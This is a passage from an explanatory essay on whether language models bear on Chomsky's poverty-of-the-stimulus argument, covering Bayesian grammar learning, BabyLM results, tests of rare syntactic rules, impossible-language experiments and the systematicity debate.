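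The other assumptions do not describe children well either. Parents don't choose their sentences to mislead a child, and speakers of the same language disagree about some sentences, so they have not all learned exactly the same grammar. Gold suggested three explanations for how children could still learn a language. Human languages might be a smaller class than theories of syntax allowed, children might receive corrections that nobody had recognised as such, or the order of sentences might be restricted. Only the first resembles Universal Grammar. Gold's standard also sets no time limit, so it doesn't show whether five years of speech are enough.

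### The Bayesian reply

Horning's 1969 proof about probabilistic grammars, which Norvig also cited, replaces Gold's adversary with a speaker who produces each sentence with a fixed probability. The learner can then apply Bayes' rule:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

Here G is a grammar and D is the set of sentences heard so far. P(G), the prior, is the probability the learner gives the grammar before hearing anything, and it is usually higher for shorter grammars. P(D | G) is the probability of those sentences if the grammar is right.

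Suppose one grammar allows 10 types of sentence, another allows 100, and each grammar makes all its types equally probable. A sentence that fits both has a probability of 1/10 under the narrower grammar and 1/100 under the broader one. Three such sentences have probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, so they favour the narrower grammar by 1,000 to 1. If the learner at first considered the broader grammar 50 times as probable because it is simpler, the narrower one still leads by 20 to 1.

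A learner can find out that a sentence is ungrammatical without being told. Suppose that half of all sentences would contain two or more "verys" if the language allowed any number of them. Twenty sentences in a row with fewer than two would then have a probability of about one in a million, so hearing them would be good evidence for a limit. But this reasoning depends on knowing roughly how speakers choose their sentences. Parents use simple sentences far more often than complicated ones, so a type of sentence that a child has never heard may just be rare.

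In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) applied Bayes' rule to what adults said to a boy called Adam when he was between two and five. They replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary, which left about 2,300 different sentence types. They compared a plain list of these types with finite-state grammars and phrase-structure grammars, scoring each by its simplicity and by how probable it made the sentences. With only the few most frequent types, the simpler grammars scored better. With all the types, a phrase-structure grammar scored best, because it can define a noun phrase once and use it in many positions. This grammar also accepted questions with a relative clause inside the subject, although the data contained none.

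Berwick and colleagues object that a grammar can contain phrases without having rules that refer to them. Such a grammar could accept "Can eagles that fly swim?" without connecting "can" to "swim". The learner also had phrase-structure grammars among its candidates from the start. Perfors and colleagues accept that a child must be able to represent such grammars. They argue only that the child need not be born preferring them, because the child can learn that preference from the data.

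### The BabyLM challenge

Neural networks offer a different test, because nobody gives them a list of candidate grammars. The test is fair only if the network trains on a realistic amount of language. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate quoted in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of the total by age five, which range from 6 to 60 million words. Large language models train on trillions of words, and a child who hears 5 million a year would need 200,000 years to hear one trillion.

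BabyLM is a competition, held since 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a separate track. The organisers supply a collection of 100 million words of text, but entrants may assemble their own. In the supplied collection, 29 million words come from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations with young children. The rest is mostly other dialogue, film subtitles, children's stories and a simplified version of Wikipedia.

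The main grammar test is BLiMP, the collection in which Kodner and colleagues had found many easy items. A model has to give the grammatical sentence in each of its 67,000 pairs the higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compare scores from several rounds in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*:

| Who chose between the sentences | Training words | Correct |
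|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | – | just under 90% |
| Adults' combined judgements | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Training it on 100 million words instead of 10 million raised its score by only five points, so most of what it learned about these sentences was available in 10 million words.

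The third round, in November 2025, attracted 32 models. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models trained on 100 million words were comparable on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT on the average of all the language tasks, which also test knowledge of the world. The winner scored 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3 and the best version of GPT-BERT 57.3. The most effective entries changed the network's design or its training task. The most popular idea was to arrange the text in a helpful order, for instance from simple to complex, but this was less effective. For the 2026 round, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* an additional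 track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

Most of the grammar in BLiMP is therefore learnable from as many words as a teenager might have heard. But the training text differs from what a child hears. The winner of the 2025 10-million-word track trained on no speech addressed to children. Entrants could also run through their text up to ten times, so a network in the larger track could process a billion words. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people keep learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this.

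Bazin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-2 networks were trained on 4.3 million words from either CHILDES or Wikipedia. The two groups scored the same on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks learn differently from children, whose surroundings ought to matter. It could equally mean that the rules in BLiMP are visible in almost any English text.

### Questions with two auxiliaries

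BLiMP mainly tests common constructions, while the argument from the poverty of the stimulus relies on rare ones. In the classic test of such a construction, from 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children ask questions of a Jabba the Hutt doll from *Star Wars*. An adult would say, for example, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." Children under about four and a half formed 38% of the questions correctly, and older children 80%. Many of the mistakes repeated the auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey is happy?" No child said "Is the boy who watching Mickey is happy?", which is what a rule of moving the first "is" to the front would produce.

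Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) gave networks a similar task in *How poor is the stimulus?* They tested the transformer, the design behind today's large models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and updates a running memory. Both trained on 9.6 million words from CHILDES and then learned to turn statements into questions. Almost none of the training questions distinguished the rule about phrases from the rule about the first auxiliary.

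The test statements did distinguish the two rules. Given "The bird that can sing will fly", a network that follows the right rule begins its question with "will", while one that moves the first auxiliary begins with "can". Both designs had learned to predict the words in child-directed speech well, but their questions matched the wrong rule more closely than the right one. The children in the 1987 study made many mistakes, but they did not move the first auxiliary.

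The networks learned only from words, while a child who asks about the boy also knows who is watching and who is happy. Yang and colleagues list later experiments in which networks formed such questions better after also learning what sentences mean, or after much longer training. Most of these experiments used artificial data, so they don't show that ordinary speech would be enough. They do suggest that something other than an inborn rule of grammar could enable learners to form these questions correctly.

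In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested even rarer sentences. A question word can belong to both halves of a sentence joined by "and", but not to only one:

- I know what Kim cooked yesterday and will eat today.
- I know what Kim cooked yesterday and will eat soup today.

The second is ungrammatical because "what" is the thing cooked but not the thing eaten. A network that has learned the rule should give "today" a higher probability than "soup" after "eat". Lan and colleagues also tested parasitic gaps, as in "Which letters did she burn without reading?" The object of "reading" can be missing only because the object of "burn" is missing too. The networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on CHILDES scored barely above chance on both constructions.

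Lan and colleagues then added examples of both constructions to the training text, and one network improved considerably. This suggests that the network could learn the rules but that natural speech contained too little evidence for them, as Chomsky's argument predicts. However, the study compared the networks with adults' judgements. At Kodner and colleagues' upper estimate of ten million words a year, a twenty-year-old has heard 200 million words, about twenty times as many as these networks trained on, and has probably read many more.

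### Four rules in one test

Researchers had mostly studied one construction at a time, with different data and scoring. Yang and colleagues therefore built a single test, POSH-Bench, from four rules that linguists often cite in support of innate grammar:

| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
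| Islands, phrases that a question word cannot leave | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding, which limits what "herself" can refer to | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

The last and subtlest rule governs when "want to" can shrink to "wanna". "Who do you want to laugh?" is grammatical, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not, because "who" refers to the person who laughs and belongs between "want" and "to". The test has 4,500 pairs in nine groups.

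In the training collections of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. Yang and colleagues removed from one version of these collections every sentence that directly supported one of the rules, such as a question with an auxiliary inside its subject. Such questions made up about 0.2% of sentences. They trained transformers, LSTMs and, for comparison, 5-gram tables of word counts. The first, second and fourth columns of figures below come from the text without direct evidence, and the third comes from unfiltered text. Guessing would score 50%.

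| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | 5-gram, 50 million | Older children in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 56% | 54% | 52% | 57% | 80% (age 4½ to 5) |
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 61% | 78% to 93% (age 4 to 5) |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 43% | 89% (age 6) |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 75% | – |

The children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the transformer chose between two sentences, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The trends are easier to compare. On binding, children improve from 58% at age four to 89% at six, while the transformer reaches only 73% after 100 million words, which is more than any estimate of what a five-year-old has heard. On questions, the transformer does not improve with more text.

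Yang and colleagues stress that the transformer scored above chance on all four rules after 10 million words without direct evidence, and conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to such generalisations. But the 5-gram model, a table of short word runs with no phrases, did slightly better than the transformer on questions and nearly as well on "wanna" at the smallest size. A score of 56% on questions is therefore no evidence that a network has found the rule about phrases. The transformer clearly beat the 5-gram model on islands and, with more text, on binding, so those results are better evidence.

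Removing the direct evidence made no consistent difference. Trained on 50 million words, the transformer scored 65% on binding without that evidence and 62% with it. So a network can learn something about a construction from sentences of other kinds. Bolhuis and colleagues claim that children can build syntactic structures even without relevant input, and that language models are uninformative because they need so much of it. But since networks can also generalise beyond direct examples, doing so is not by itself a sign of inborn grammar, although children evidently do it better.

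Child-directed text had one clear advantage, on "wanna". Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 26% on it, far below chance, because the word hardly ever occurs there. Yang and colleagues found child-directed text more useful than Wikipedia across question formation, binding and "wanna" together, which the BLiMP experiment with 4.3 million words did not.

### Why babies need fewer words

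In August 2026 several news outlets reported that babies still learn language more efficiently than AI. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised *MIT Technology Review*'s interviews with researchers rather than a new experiment. The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank said that toddlers produce understandable sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words would be a "nonsense generator".

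Frank's comparison is right about efficiency, but it doesn't separate grammar from everything else a speaker needs. A sentence can be nonsense and still be grammatical, as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" shows. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with the GPT-2 design on 30 million words, it chose the right sentence in 79% of the pairs about islands and 53% of those about questions. Its grammar was incomplete, but even with perfect grammar its output would be strange if it lacked knowledge about the world.

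One explanation for the gap is that children get more than words. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a 2025 framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues, who argue that children learn through all their senses and by actively exploring. The framework brings together existing research and does not measure how much each factor contributes.

Uri Hasson's group at Princeton tested what a learner can get from sound alone, in a study that *Science* published in the autumn of 2026. The Russian science journalist Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) describes it in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*. For each of eight children, the researchers trained a separate network with no built-in knowledge of language on recordings of what the child heard in their first thousand days. One part of the network divided the sound into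 20-millisecond slices, and another learned to predict what came next. The recordings ran in their original order, and at the end of each day the network replayed that day's material to imitate how sleep consolidates memory.

The networks took about a simulated year to learn the sounds of English and then learned several thousand words, at almost the same rate as real children. Networks that received only part of the recordings learned far fewer words. Networks that skipped the daily review also learned far fewer, even with plenty of input. This gives some support to the BabyLM organisers' view that a learner can benefit from old input, though reviewing one day's speech involves less repetition than ten passes through everything. The experiment tested only sounds and words, so it does not show whether networks trained the same way would learn how to form a question.

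### Giving a network a bias

BabyLM also provides evidence about the bias that ordinary networks start with. In a test called MSGS, a network learns to sort sentences from examples that fit both a superficial feature, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". It is then tested on sentences where the two features disagree. Bazin and colleagues report that the winner of the first 100-million-word track had a weak bias towards grammatical features, while most other entries relied on superficial ones. A child with a bias towards superficial features would be likely to form questions by moving the first "is".

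McCoy and Griffiths (2025) gave a network a different bias in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They used the method that McCoy and his colleagues had used for syllables, but drew the invented languages from a prior, P(G), over rules that could combine, repeat and nest symbols. After each round of practice, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next language faster. This biased the network towards the kinds of pattern that were likely under the prior.

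The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from few examples, about as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule directly. McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on English from CHILDES. It did slightly better than an ordinary network of the same design, both at predicting the text and on tests of grammar. The modest gain is unsurprising, since a learner of English must pick up thousands of words and how each is used, and a bias toward nesting helps with only part of that.

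Yang and colleagues tested three other biases, each on 10 million words:

- **Nesting.** The network first trained on strings of matching brackets, which contain nested pairs but no words.
- **Sentence structure.** During training, a parser told the network which words in each sentence belong together, and the network learned to direct its attention accordingly.
- **Short memory.** The network at first gave more weight to nearby words and gradually took in more distant ones, on the theory that a young child's limited memory makes learning easier.

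The bias towards sentence structure improved scores on BLiMP and two similar tests the most, followed by the short memory. On POSH-Bench the effects were small and uneven. The bias towards sentence structure helped with binding and questions, and brackets combined with short memory helped with islands. None of the biases consistently closed the gap with children.

These experiments support Chomsky's premise that an unbiased learner would not reliably learn the rule about phrases from a child's input, at least for the networks tested so far. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and they are right about models trained on as much data as a child gets. A single network that formed questions as reliably as a five-year-old after training on 30 million words would overturn that conclusion.

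The claim that children have an inborn endowment for grammar, and not just some bias in how they learn, has much less support. Nesting and limited memory are not specific to language, and both can help a network learn grammar. The most grammatical of the three biases, which came with an analysis of every training sentence, did not produce childlike learning either. Networks also lack much else that a child has, such as people to talk to and a reason to understand them. Until researchers can supply these, they cannot tell how much of the remaining gap between networks and children is due to the lack of an inborn endowment for grammar.

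Engineers can train a machine on more words than a child hears. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on the questions in POSH-Bench, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine groups of sentences. Even if children need an inborn grammar, a machine can learn these rules without one if it has enough text.

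## Do language models tell possible languages from impossible ones?

A model that can learn English grammar from enough text may also be able to learn grammars that no child could. Chomsky believes language models can learn such grammars, and this was the main scientific complaint in his 2023 essay. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) quote an email in which he compared such models to a theory of physics consisting of the words "Anything goes". The theory would fit every real law of nature and every impossible one, so it would explain nothing.

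The usual example of an impossible rule is one that counts words. Suppose English speakers made a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word, as in "Paolo eats the not pear". The rule is easy to state, but linguists know of no language with a rule like it.

### Experiments with people

Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, scanned the brains of German speakers, about a dozen in each experiment, while they learned a few rules of Italian or Japanese. They also learned invented rules that used the same words but broke the principles of Universal Grammar, for instance by counting word positions. Activity in Broca's area, a region at the front left of the brain that helps to process grammar, increased as they learned the real rules but did not increase in this way for the invented ones.

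The scans suggest that people handle the two kinds of rule differently, but they don't show that the impossible kind can't be learned. As Futrell and Mahowald point out, the volunteers learned the invented version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real one. This fits Chomsky's prediction in *Aspects* that people might master such rules as a puzzle, using other abilities. The volunteers were also adults who already spoke a language with ordinary grammar, which may have prepared them for the real rules. The brain response may not be specific to language, since in a later experiment with sixteen Italian speakers, the same area responded to flexible rules about visual patterns but not to rules about fixed distances.

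*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes how other researchers taught Epun, an invented language with some impossible rules, to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages and limited general abilities. They expected him to struggle because he could not fall back on general problem-solving. He did struggle, but one very unusual learner is weak evidence about everyone else.

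The best test would be to expose children only to impossible languages, but Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* that this would be deeply unethical. So when Bolhuis and colleagues say that children cannot acquire rules based on word order, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the mistakes children never make when they form questions.

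### Perplexity

Nobody has to worry about the upbringing of a neural network, so experimenters can train one on an impossible language and nothing else. They usually measure what it has learned by its perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity is the number of equally probable options that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, on average, about the next word:

perplexity = 2ᴬ, where A is the average of log₂(1/*p*)

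Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The words then take 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits to record, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. If another model gives each word half the probability the first model did, the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 2³, or 8. A model that has learned a language better has a lower perplexity.

### Scrambled, reversed and counted English

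In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) made impossible languages out of English by altering every sentence in the BabyLM collection according to a rule. The table applies their main rules to an invented example. It shows changes to whole words, but most of the rules applied to the pieces of words that the network reads.

| Language | Rule | "She keeps two old boats in Oslo" becomes |
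|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | boats in She two Oslo keeps old |
| Fixed shuffle | The same scrambled order for all sentences of one length | old She Oslo two in keeps boats |
| Local shuffle | The same scrambled order within each group of three | two She keeps in old boats Oslo |
| Even–odd | Every second word first, then the others | She two boats Oslo keeps old in |
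| Partial reversal | A marker, R, at a random point, and everything after it reversed | She keeps R Oslo in boats old two |
| Full reversal | The same marker, and the whole sentence reversed | Oslo in boats old two R keeps She |
| Word counting | The verb loses its ending, and a marker for singular (S) or plural (P) comes four words later | She keep two old boats in S Oslo |

Each family had a control language. The control for the shuffles was ordinary English. The control for the reversals was English with R inserted and nothing reversed. For the counting rule, it was English with the marker right after the verb, as in "She keep S two old boats in Oslo".

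For each language, Kallini and colleagues trained five copies of the smallest GPT-2 from different random starting points. They trained each copy for 3,000 steps, or 10 to 12 passes through the text, and measured perplexity along the way on 10,000 test sentences. Clear differences appeared after about 500 steps. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, where smaller groups gave lower perplexity. Ordinary English stayed lowest throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

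Perplexity over a whole sentence is a poor test of the counting rule, because the rule affects only the marker. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured the surprisal of the marker alone, in bits, which is lower when a network predicts the marker better. Surprisal was lowest in the control language, where the marker came straight after the verb. The networks still learned to expect the marker four words or word pieces later, and they predicted it better when the rule counted word pieces than when it counted whole words.

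In a third experiment, the researchers fed a network the start of a sentence with a singular subject, then replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the same sentence with a plural subject. If the network then gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one, that part carried the information about number. In the control and counting languages, this information was at the subject in the early layers and at the last position before the marker in later layers. The control networks reached nearly 100% on this test by about training step 1,500, earlier than the others. GPT-2 therefore learned the counting languages more slowly than the control languages, but by much the same mechanism.

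### Noise and complexity

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply that the hardest of these languages are merely random or complicated. An experiment they published in 2020 was the only one that Chomsky's essay cited to support its claim. In it, an older kind of network learned subject–verb agreement even in partly reversed sentences.

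They are right about the random shuffle. Five different words have 120 possible orders. If only one of these is normal English, shuffling adds log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits, to the sentence. That is 1.4 bits per word, which multiplies the perplexity by about 2.6. No learner could avoid this increase, so we can't infer anything about GPT-2's biases from the result.

The other languages are not noisy in this sense, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the original sentence. A perfect predictor would therefore reach the same perplexity on them as on the control, so any gap must come from the learner. But the fixed shuffle uses a separate arbitrary order for each sentence length, which Bowers and Mitchell compare to learning many languages instead of one. Almost any learner would find that hard. Simple rules such as reversal and counting are more informative, and the gaps for those were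 small.

Bowers and Mitchell think that a model that easily learns even some impossible languages cannot be an adequate model of people. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 experiments, answer that every impossible language was harder to learn than English, and that Musso's volunteers learned impossible rules too. In their view, a bias can be a mild preference instead of an absolute limit. A mild preference might still explain why no language has rules that depend on counting words, if each generation of learners shifted the language slightly towards what was easier. Testing this would take a model of how languages change as well as a model of learning.

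Linguists also disagree about which languages are impossible. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages by impossibility without a theory that explains the ranking. Full reversal is an especially doubtful example of an impossible language. In Chomsky's own theory, Merge doesn't put words in any particular order, so reversed English has all the phrases of English, and a learner that relied only on phrase structure should find it just as easy. A network that learns reversed English well may therefore still be using structure.

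### Closeness and phrases

Chomsky's argument depends on the contrast between rules about phrases, or constituents, and rules about word positions. Tim Hunter's reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the experiments don't test this contrast. In the impossible counting language, the marker comes four words after the verb. In the control, it comes straight after the verb, but that rule can also be stated as a word position, "zero words after the verb", without mentioning phrases. The networks may simply have preferred the shorter distance.

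Kallini and colleagues themselves suspect that GPT-2 has a preference of this sort, for information locality, which is the tendency of words that help to predict each other to stand close together. This would explain why scrambling within small groups does less harm than scrambling a whole sentence. Human languages do show this tendency, and finding a preference for it in a network is worthwhile.

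However, a preference for short distances gives the wrong answer in Chomsky's best examples. In "Can eagles that fly swim?", "can" belongs with "swim", but a learner that only preferred short distances would choose "fly" because it is closer. So although the 2024 results count against the claim that GPT-2 learns everything equally well, they do not show that it has the bias Chomsky attributes to children.

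### Tests in many languages

The 2024 experiments used only training text based on English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the shuffles, and added full reversal, in 12 languages from four families. They trained three small GPT-2 networks on each language, using translations of the same sentences. The English version had about 10 million words. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all of its altered versions every time they measured it. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference.

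Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, obtained nearly the opposite result. They trained the same kind of network on 90 million words and punctuation marks of Wikipedia in each of nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They compared each language with six altered versions of it. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 27 expected by chance (*p* = 0.892). Many of the learning curves almost coincided. Bowers and Mitchell note that an earlier paper by the same three researchers and Roni Katzir also found that models learn some impossible languages well, including partly reversed ones.

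The two groups disagree less than their totals suggest. Both tested a language in which every pair of neighbouring words swaps places. Ziv and colleagues found the real language easier than this one in 8 of 9 cases, which is close to the other group's 11 of 12. The groups differ on full reversal, which Ziv and colleagues found easier than the real language in 7 of 9 cases. The same was true of their mildest alteration, which swaps only the first and third words.

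Ziv and colleagues divided text into words differently from the earlier experimenters and did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They admit that such choices could have changed the results, but argue that a sound measure of human-like learning should not be so sensitive to them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on small gaps in perplexity. It also applies to Ziv and colleagues' own count, which treats a tiny gap the same as a large one.

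Both groups also found that perplexity does not separate all real languages from all impossible ones. For Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English scrambled in groups of three, and a program that sorted real from impossible languages by perplexity scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect. In the other experiment, Russian and Italian had higher perplexity than every altered version of the other seven languages. But this is a severe test, because real languages differ in how they build words, which affects perplexity whatever the learner's biases, and because no child has to choose between Russian and scrambled English.

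### Word orders that no language uses

Some word orders break no known law of grammar but never seem to occur. There are 24 ways to order a determiner such as "these", a number, an adjective and a noun. English uses "these three old boats", and Italian usually puts the adjective last. Typologists, who compare the world's languages, have found no language that uses the order "boats three these old". Yang, Aoyama and colleagues rearranged the noun phrases of English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese into five of the 24 orders, including two that no known language uses.

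Perplexity did not distinguish the orders that occur from those that don't. All five altered versions had lower perplexity than the real languages, though the difference was clear only in English. This is probably because the alterations made the text more regular. English speakers sometimes depart from their usual order, as in "a beautiful five days", but the altered text never did. Even a version of English that always used the normal English order had lower perplexity than real English.

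The researchers then compared pairs of sentences, one in the natural order and one in the altered order. Their score was how often a network trained on the real language preferred the natural version, minus how often a network trained on the altered language preferred the altered version. If the figures were 98% and 95%, for example, the score would be 0.03. A positive score means the network trained on the altered language learned its own order less reliably.

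Scores for the two unused orders were positive in all four languages, which suggests a bias like the one in human languages. But in English and Chinese the scores were positive for all five orders, including the usual one. Some of the effect may therefore come from the artificial text. Bowers and Mitchell quote a similar warning from Xu and colleagues, who said in a 2025 paper on implausible word orders that noise in their altered text might account for some or all of their findings.

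### The 2026 experiments

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compared GPT-2 with an LSTM. They used two impossible languages. One reversed every sentence. The other added "not" at the end of a sentence with an odd number of words and at the beginning of one with an even number. They trained on 10,000 short generated sentences and separately on BabyLM text. Converted to perplexity, GPT-2's final training results were:

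| Training text | Ordinary English | Odd–even "not" | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences | 2.3 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| BabyLM | 16.6 | 15.3 | 34.4 |

GPT-2 did much worse on reversed English than on English in both cases. On the more varied BabyLM text, it did about as well with the odd–even rule as with English. The LSTM did about equally well on all the languages, so the differences in GPT-2's results may depend on the network's design.

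Wang and Ma trained only one network for each condition, and they warn that this rules out statistical conclusions. Their ordinary English also lacked the extra "not", so it was not a matched control. In a long sentence, a single "not" has little effect on the average, and the BabyLM figures cannot show whether GPT-2 had learned where to put it.

All these networks were small. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on the languages of Kallini and colleagues. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each impossible language than on its control:

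| Language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Even–odd | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Word counting | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

The gaps for partial reversal and word counting nearly vanish in the largest model, but the gap for the random shuffle does not shrink. That is expected if the gap comes from noise that no learner can remove. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models support Chomsky's claim better than small ones do. They overstate the result when they call performance on impossible languages nearly equivalent, since the largest model still had 17% higher perplexity on the fixed shuffle.

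A more serious limitation is that the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Jia and colleagues only trained them further, on about 10 million words of each impossible language. The models had already learned English and had to learn how to rearrange it. They were more like Musso's adult volunteers, who also did well, than like a child who hears an impossible language from birth.

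### An experiment that could decide

Whether models share human limits is still open, because most of the altered languages differ from English in several ways at once. A better experiment would use two languages that differ only in whether a rule refers to phrases. Take English sentences whose verbs have objects, and move the singular or plural marker in one of two ways:

| Rule | A three-word object | A one-word object |
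|---|---|---|
| After the whole object | She keep two old boats S in Oslo | She keep boats S in Oslo |
| After three words | She keep two old boats S in Oslo | She keep boats in Oslo S |

The number of words in the counting rule should match the average length of an object, so that the average distance between marker and verb is the same in both languages. Both languages contain the same information, and both rules are short. This answers the complaints about noise, complexity and distance. Kallini and Potts report that Hunter has proposed new pairs of languages designed to show the role of phrases.

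The experimenters would train networks of several sizes from scratch on each language and compare how quickly they learned to predict the marker. They would train other networks only on sentences where the two rules give the same result, such as those with three-word objects, and then test them on sentences where the rules give different results. This would show which rule a network learns when its data fit both. The result could depend on the training task. Futrell and Mahowald describe work by Ahuja and colleagues in which networks learned to form questions by the rule about phrases, although earlier networks had learned a rule about word order from the same data.

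People would have to learn the same two rules, preferably with made-up words, and preferably the volunteers would speak many different languages. If people and networks both tended to adopt the phrase rule, and both had more difficulty learning the counting rule by a similar margin, the networks would share this human limit. If people tended to adopt the phrase rule but the networks adopted both rules equally often, or the counting rule more often, Chomsky would be right about those networks. The volunteers would still be adults, so the experiment could not settle what a child can learn.

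### Whether a machine needs human limits

A psychologist who uses a network as a model of children wants it to have difficulty with the same things children do, but an engineer has no reason to want this. Jia and colleagues treat difficulty with impossible languages as a fault to correct, and they designed a training method that lowered one model's perplexity on a fixed shuffle from 7.37 to 6.97. For research on people, Kallini and Potts suggest instead reducing a network's nearly perfect memory for long strings of words, in the hope that it would then learn in a more human way.

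Limits do have a practical benefit. Bowers and Mitchell cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learner can be better than average on some kinds of data only if it is worse on others. A child who never considers counting rules has fewer possibilities to rule out, and so may need to hear less speech. An engineer with trillions of words can use a less restricted learner, and may want one that can also handle computer code or a cipher.

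Chomsky's essay treats the failure to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones as a defect of intelligence. But a learner can pick up an impossible language and still recognise that it is impossible. A linguist needs only a few seconds to learn the rule that puts "not" after the third word, and still knows that no human language works that way. A machine could know this too, without having a child's limits on what it can learn.

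## Do reasoning and explanation need built-in rules?

Even a machine with perfect grammar might be unable to reason. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires symbols that a mind can take apart and rearrange, and that neural networks as such lack them. Their case for built-in rules does not depend on any detail of Chomsky's grammar.

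### "John loves the girl"

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of language "systematicity". A phrase book doesn't have it, so a tourist might learn from one how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

Systematicity is easy to explain if sentences have parts. If an English sentence can consist of any noun phrase, a verb, and any other noun phrase, one rule produces both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John." Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought. They argue that people who can think the first can also think the second, so the two thoughts must consist of the same parts in different positions.

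A neural network might instead have one unit that stands for John as the one who loves and an unrelated unit for John as the one who is loved. Training could then produce the first unit without the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can behave systematically, for instance if its units carry out a symbolic program, as the transistors in a computer do, but they objected that nothing about networks makes them behave this way.

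They also thought that animals without language think systematically. They were willing to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture where a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger. If so, systematic thought does not come from human grammar, and their argument is a reason to build symbols into a machine but not Universal Grammar.

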